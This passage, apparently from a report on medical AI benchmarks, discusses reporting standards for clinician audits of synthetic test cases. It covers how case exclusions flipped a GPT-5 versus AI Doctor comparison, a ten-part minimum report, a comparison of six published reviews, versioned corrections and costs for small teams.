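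The team did record which cases they left out of the comparison, and these exclusions affect one of the results. They ran both systems on 261 cases, then excluded seven, six because AI Doctor hadn't finished them and one because GPT-5 hadn't. The table shows how many cases each system completed without a critical safety failure, such as recommending amoxicillin to a patient with a penicillin allergy. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

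| Version of the paper | GPT-5 | AI Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 257 of 261 (98.5%) | 254 of 261 (97.3%) |
| Revised | 251 of 254 (98.8%) | 253 of 254 (99.6%) |

GPT-5 was ahead in the first version and AI Doctor in the second. A simple explanation that fits the counts is that the first version treated unfinished runs as failures and the second left them out. Kozlova and colleagues argue that AI Doctor may not finish because it needs more information, which isn't the same as giving dangerous advice. The argument is reasonable, but readers can judge it only because they know which cases the team excluded and why.

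### The minimum report

A team can't recover most of this evidence later. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* recommends settling the design and analysis of an agreement study before it begins, and an audit team should also decide by then what it will record. A report needs at least these ten parts:

1. The full questionnaire, including the answer options, the instructions and any practice cases. If a paper states only that 95% of cases were "clinically accurate", readers can't tell whether anyone asked about allergies.
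2. Who the reviewers were, and their ties to the authors. This covers specialty, licence, country and pay, and whether each reviewer is an author, a colleague or an employee. Codes can replace names, as long as readers can see which verdicts came from people with a stake in the result.
3. What reviewers saw at each stage, and what the team hid from them. Tam and colleagues use "blinded" to mean that evaluators don't know whether a person or a model wrote a text. If every record is synthetic, it matters more when the reviewers saw the reference answer.
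4. How the team drew the cases. Readers need the size of the benchmark, the number of cases from each group or template, and the method of selection to work out what the sample shows about the unread cases.
5. Each reviewer's verdicts from before any discussion, in a file with one row per reviewer, case and question. Readers can then calculate whichever agreement coefficient they prefer and find the disputed cases.
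6. The rule for combining verdicts, including who settled disagreements and whether the team chose the rule before seeing the results. The same verdicts can reject no cases under one rule and a tenth of them under another.
7. The detection rate on seeded errors and the false alarm rate, with the numbers behind both. Without them, a low fault rate could mean either good cases or inattentive reviewers.
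8. Every case that the team changed or dropped, with the reason. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether it removed faulty cases or merely difficult ones.
9. The version that the reviewers read, with its date and hash, and the version of the model that generated it. If the team edited cases after the review, the approval doesn't cover the edits.
10. A way to report errors found after release, and the name of whoever decides on them. Every audit misses some faults, and users will find some of those.

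### What six papers published

The next table compares six earlier reviews on the parts of an audit report that usually appear in the paper itself. It leaves out the detection rate, which few teams measure, and the questionnaire, version and correction procedure, which may be in an online repository. IatroBench's physicians scored models' responses, and Synthetic Hospital's physicians guessed which charts were real, so neither review was a full audit of the cases. A dash means it is unclear whether the team published the information.

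| Review | Who reviewed | What they saw | How cases were drawn | Form of the verdicts | Combination rule | Changes to cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinDEF | Yes, but not who was licensed | – | – | Majority verdicts | Yes | – |
| IatroBench | Yes | Yes | – | Averages and agreement | Not needed | – |
| BRIE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Counts at each stage | Yes | Yes |
| SimSUM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Averages and penalties | Yes | Yes, after an automatic check |
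| Synthetic Hospital | Yes | Yes | Yes | Totals | Not needed | – |
| MedCalc-Bench, physicians' recomputation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Totals | Not needed | Yes |

All six papers describe the reviewers, and most explain what the reviewers saw. But they report the reviewers' verdicts mainly as averages, totals or majorities, which makes the verdicts harder to use. The teams could publish the individual verdicts with little extra work, since they must have had them to calculate these summaries.

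### Corrections after release

When a user reports a wrong reference answer, the team should publish the correction under a new version number and keep the old version available. Anyone who reports a score should name the version. MedCalc-Bench already has several versions, and their scores aren't comparable. If a team changes three reference answers in a 200-case benchmark, a model's score can move by up to 1.5 percentage points, which may be more than the gap between two leading models.

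A public log makes each change easy to check. For the pneumonia case, the entry might read: "Version 1.1. Reference treatment changed from amoxicillin to doxycycline. The record lists anaphylaxis to penicillin." The entry should also give the date, who reported the fault, who approved the change and whether a clinician reviewed the whole case again. If the old answer was right until a guideline changed, the log should state that, because the audit didn't miss anything.

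User reports are a biased sample of the remaining faults, because developers have a reason to examine the cases their own model got "wrong" but little reason to question a case where it matched the reference answer. If the team relies on these reports alone, the corrections will tend to favour the developers who complain most. To limit this, the team can have someone with no model in the ranking approve the changes, and can periodically recheck a random sample of cases.

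Later reports can also show that the original audit was too optimistic. If a team estimated that five faulty cases remained and users have since found 12, the team should correct the estimate as well as the cases.

### The cost for small teams

One objection to these demands is that only large laboratories could meet them. Researchers with a few thousand dollars might skip clinician review or not release a benchmark at all. The field would then depend more on companies that test their own products.

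Most of the ten parts record work that the team has to do anyway. Two reviewers who each answer 14 questions about 100 cases produce 2,800 verdicts, which fit in one spreadsheet. Saving the questionnaire, the sampling method and a hash takes minutes. Money doesn't guarantee good records, since a company with its own physicians produced Doctorina MedBench.

Seeding errors makes an audit more expensive. At the rates assumed earlier, two reviewers can read a 100-case benchmark for $1,200. If the team adds 20 pairs of records, each with one copy containing a seeded error and one unaltered copy, and each reviewer reads one copy from each pair, the extra reading costs $240. The team also has to pay another clinician to confirm the errors.

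Measuring the detection rate more precisely would take about 100 planted errors. That would double the reviewers' fees to $2,400, and a quarter of the records each reviewer read would contain one. A small team should therefore publish the rough estimate from 20 errors with its confidence interval, or say that it didn't measure the rate.

TRIPOD-LLM already allows this kind of answer for some items. For instance, authors who evaluate a model in a healthcare setting can provide a study protocol or state that they didn't prepare one. A journal could likewise require an answer for each of the ten parts without setting a minimum budget or detection rate.

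A team may be unable to publish verdicts that quote the cases. Hospitals may not allow quotations from real charts, and a team that keeps its test cases secret can't release passages that give away the answers. Either way, the team can publish the verdicts with case codes and leave out the quotations. Readers could still calculate agreement between reviewers and count the cases each reviewer rejected, but they couldn't check whether a rejection was justified.
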